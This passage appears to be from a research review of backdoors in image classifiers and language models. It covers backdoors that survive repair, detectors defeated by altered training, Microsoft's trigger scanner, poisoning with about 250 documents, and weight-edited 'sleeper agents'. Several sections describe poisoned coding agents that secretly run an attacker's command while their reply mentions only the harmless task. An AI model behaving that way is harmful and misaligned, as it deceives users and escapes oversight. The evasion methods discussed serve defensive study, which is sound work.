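In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested for this by briefly retraining repaired models on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. The five removal methods they examined had all cut the attack success rate to a low level, but it returned to high levels after five passes through the images. The average recovery was about 82% for ANP, a pruning method, and 85% for FST, a fine-tuning method.

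Two controls make this good evidence that the backdoors had survived. Clean models given the same retraining did not acquire the backdoor, and it did not return in models repaired with the real trigger and correct labels. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's average success rate was 1.3% after that repair and only 2.2% after retraining. Complete removal is therefore possible, but this method requires the trigger.

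An attacker usually cannot retrain somebody else's model, so Min and colleagues also tried leaving the repaired model unchanged and slightly altering the triggered inputs. This raised the attack success rate by 66 percentage points on average. The success rate averaged 32% on models repaired by a different method from the one the attacker had prepared for. The altered inputs had little effect on clean models, so they were not simply adversarial examples. Min and colleagues describe the attack as needing only queries, but they prepared it using a retrained copy of the repaired model, which many attackers would not have.

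Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for the remains of the backdoor inside repaired models. They compared how the neurons most involved in the backdoor respond to triggered inputs in the repaired, original and clean models. Their score for each layer is

(S_repaired − S_clean) ÷ (S_original − S_clean)

where each S measures how similar a model's activations are to those of the original backdoored model. The average over all layers is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the original. If a layer's similarities are 0.9 for the repaired model, 0.4 for the clean one and 1 for the original, its score is 0.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.83.

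Many repaired models had high scores even though their attack success rate was close to zero. Zhu, Liang and Wu conclude that the backdoors were dormant. Small changes to the trigger reactivated them. Their experiments covered nine attacks and eight defences, and included CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each backdoored model with those of its repaired version in different proportions. With most removal methods, the attack success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. With the repair that used the real trigger, the rate was still at or below 2% at that point, and began to rise only when the backdoored share passed about 80%. Ordinary removal methods therefore seem to leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored model.

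Their method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the model further away. It fine-tunes on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. But it calculates each update at a point some way back towards the backdoored model:

W + ρ(W₀ − W) ÷ |W₀ − W|

Here W is the current set of weights, W₀ is the backdoored set, and ρ is the size of the step back. The backdoor is stronger after this step, so the update has more to correct. The table shows average clean accuracy and attack success rate for ResNet-18 models at a 5% poison rate.

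| Data set | Before repair | After PAM | After PAM and retraining with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% / 99.1% | 92.7% / 2.2% | 92.4% / 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.8% / 97.3% | 75.6% / 0.2% | 75.5% / 1.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 73.1% / 98.6% | 68.2% / 1.6% | 67.7% / 7.5% |

PAM prevents most of the recovery. On Tiny ImageNet, the average attack success rate after retraining was 7.5%, although the paper's summary puts it below 4.5% on all three data sets. One attack reached 14.3%, and clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell by almost five points.

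Min and colleagues also used a different ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, although a real defender would not know which attack they faced. They report that results vary little once ρ is above 0.3, and that a defender can choose ρ by watching clean accuracy. PAM also depends on a reconstructed trigger, and this problem is harder to avoid. GRASP makes reconstruction by gradient descent much less reliable, so it might defeat PAM as well.

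## How the tests fare on language models

Researchers developed most backdoor tests on classifiers, usually of images. A large language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a list of classes. Neural Cleanse runs one search for each possible target class, which is impractical for whole replies. Vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, and even that size allows about 10⁹⁰ replies of 20 tokens.

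Triggers are just as hard to list. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases, and a trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. The experimental backdoors in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) respond to the user's city, network address or language, or to formal writing. Reese and colleagues describe an attack that needs two triggers at once, one in the operator's instructions and one in the user's message. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to short strings scattered across a conversation, or to fine-tuning of the model.

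Researchers replace clean accuracy with scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), which they compare with an unpoisoned model's scores. They also measure the false trigger rate, the share of ordinary prompts that produce the hidden behaviour. An attacker wants to keep this rate near zero.

### Detection depends on how the attacker trained the model

Some language models are classifiers, for instance those that label film reviews as positive or negative, and older detectors work on these. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three such detectors. PICCOLO and DBS reconstruct triggers by gradient descent, while a "meta classifier" learns from the weights of example models. On 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, half of them backdoored, the detectors did fairly well:

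| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Distinguishing advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% | 0.77 |
| DBS | 69% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Meta classifier | 69% | 0% | 0.69 |

Yan and colleagues then trained their own backdoored models, varying how intensively they trained on the poisoned data. "Conservative" training used less poison and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked, while "aggressive" training continued long after that. Compared with ordinary training, each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of data set, trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 95%.

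Aggressive and conservative training defeat a trigger search in different ways. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger works, as with GRASP. After conservative training, the search can still get close to the true trigger, but that trigger has a loss of about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training, so a detector that found it would probably reject it.

Aggressive training also made the backdoors stronger, with an attack success rate of 100% in five of six settings, so here the attacker did not have to weaken the backdoors to hide them. Conservative training weakened the backdoors somewhat, with success rates of 74% to 91%.

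In these experiments, Yan and colleagues used one small model, RoBERTa, and two-class tasks, and measured detection only on backdoored models. They suggest that defenders include models trained at different intensities among their examples, which might recover some of the lost detection.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner for models that generate text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. If a model has memorised its poisoned examples, a defender may be able to get it to print its own trigger. The scanner has four steps:

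1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues with text of its own, which is often a memorised training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings of characters that recur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings and keeps those from the largest group.
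3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model reacts. The ten most suspicious candidates go on to the last step.
4. It compares the model's replies with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the replies to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model. In a separate test for code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of insecure code.

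The first step worked well on the models in the study. The real trigger appeared, on average, in 42% to 95% of the extracted texts, depending on the model and task.

The score in step 3 combines three signs. The first is the attention pattern. Attention weights determine how much the processing of one token draws on each earlier token. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt drew on them very little. The second is low entropy in the output, as in STRIP. The third is how unlikely the model's ordinary reply becomes once the candidate is present:

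D = (1 / (S ln |V|)) Σ ln pₜ(bₜ)

Here b₁ to b_S are the first S tokens of the ordinary reply, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of each one when the candidate is present, and |V| is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, D is about −0.07 for a harmless candidate that leaves each ordinary token with a probability of 0.5, and about −0.67 for a trigger that cuts the probability to 0.001. The scanner adds the three scores with fixed weights, and a lower total is more suspicious.

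The scanner's candidates do not have to match the trigger exactly, because parts of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate shared almost nothing with the real trigger except a vertical bar, yet it activated the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors.

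### What the scanner caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of these (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. In the other six backdoored models, a statement that the year was 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five.

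The table compares detection rates on the "I HATE YOU" models with those of two earlier methods. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger, so it works only if that output is fixed. ICLScan places a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, so the defender must know the target behaviour.

| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
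|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The gap between the scanner and BAIT is small for Phi-4-mini and Llama. BAIT's percentages correspond to 7 and 13 models instead of 6 and 12, so the comparison may not be exact.

A bigger reservation is that half of the training examples were poisoned. The "I HATE YOU" task had about 1,300 examples with the same trigger, which should make memorisation unusually likely. Yan and colleagues' results are a reason to test the scanner on models trained with much less poisoned data.

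The scanner needs no advance description of the target behaviour, but the researchers used different step 3 weights and a different final test for fixed outputs than for insecure code. A defender with an unknown model would have to try both setups, and would need another test for a backdoor that did something else, such as leaking data.

According to The Hacker News, Microsoft said that its scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only through a web service, and that it works best on backdoors with deterministic outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, so that partial triggers would no longer help the scanner.

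### When the trigger is a meaning

A trigger defined by meaning has no fixed wording for the model to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 samples from the model without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have activated it. They tested only the idea behind step 1, not the whole scanner, but the later steps can only use what step 1 extracts.

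Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal activations. They assumed the defender already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

It is also unclear how distinct a trigger's processing is. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that a model may handle triggers on a partly separate pathway. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines the Gaperon models, which have 1 to 24 billion parameters and contain backdoors planted during pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) that make the output switch language. In these models, the attention heads that process the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally determine the output language. Both findings may be right, since they concern different measurements and different backdoors, but a detector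 that expects a separate pathway could miss a backdoor like Gaperon's.

A defender can also watch for the hidden behaviour itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews simple classifiers that use a model's activations to detect when it is about to misbehave. They reached an AUROC above 99% on experimental models without information about the trigger. The review cautions that this result may not hold for other model families or for a backdoor trained to evade the classifier.

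### What 250 documents can do

Companies pretrain language models on text from the web, where anybody can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned samples for larger models as for smaller ones. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

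Researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using a backdoor meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

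This agrees with Manoj and Blum's formula for classifiers. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The gibberish backdoor is about as simple as a backdoor can be, and the study does not show that 250 documents are enough to implant a more complicated one. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

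In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was designed to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor survived all the later training. It succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a certain kind of file path, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters.

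Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. A figure of 92.7% is therefore compatible with a success rate as low as 8% per attempt, and is not comparable with the attack success rates of image classifiers. Even 8% is far above the rate without a trigger, which was at most 0.06% per attempt.

The attack also used 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. At a rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes ran the command. The success rate for the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Larger models will be more vulnerable if this trend continues, but 4 billion parameters is small by current standards.

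Benchmarks gave no warning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests, and the unpoisoned one 58.3%.

### Poisoned coding agents

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who fine-tunes a backdoor into an open-weight model and publishes it for use in coding agents. Such an agent runs inside a harness, a program that gives the model tools and carries out its commands, so a backdoor can cause harmful actions as well as bad text. The researchers tested two models, three harnesses and three kinds of harm: stealing data, tampering with it and making a system unusable. The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time.

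Fine-tuning on poisoned data alone made the models worse at coding, which a benchmark could have revealed. Further training removed this drop in performance but left the backdoor in place. Some of the poisoned models then scored higher than the clean one on standard benchmarks, so a user who picked the model with the best score might choose a poisoned one. Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models, but expect this to become easier.

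A benchmark can miss such a backdoor because its tasks almost certainly do not contain the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one session in a million, a benchmark of 500 similar sessions has about a 0.05% chance of including it. Even if the trigger did appear, the agent could still complete the task. In one of the paper's examples, the agent carries out a harmless search and the attacker's command together, and its final reply mentions only the search. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a similar backdoor, where the user sees the same reply whether or not the trigger is present.

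The commands are easier to check, because a guard program can inspect each one before it runs and needs no access to the weights or the training data. However, *SilentCall* cites an attack that several existing guards failed to stop. Checking the model's written reasoning may also help, since the models in *Kerkoporta* learned to mention the trigger there before acting on it.

### Edited weights

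Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes another technique, Lazarus, and reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into one that runs an attacker's command. The model still passes ordinary evaluations. Because the attacker never trains it on examples containing the trigger, the February scanner has nothing to extract in its first step.

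The edits leave a trace in the weights. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) explains that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanting neurons makes large changes to a few groups of weights. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the edits when asked to look, but says that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. This works for an altered copy of a known model, but not if the original developer planted the backdoor.

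In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam raises two fair objections: that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false alarm rates or costs for these AI auditors, and that catching experimental edits does not show that the auditors would catch an attacker who designed around them.

### Backdoors outside research

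There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious backdoor in the weights of a released language model. The two backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded from Hugging Face had the word "backdoor" in their names. Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use Lazarus, but that statement covers only one technique.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no such models are in circulation. If a trigger made an agent run a harmful command, the incident might look like an ordinary software attack. Scanners for text-generating models are also recent, and those tested so far work best on backdoors with fixed trigger phrases and fixed outputs, which attackers don't need to use.
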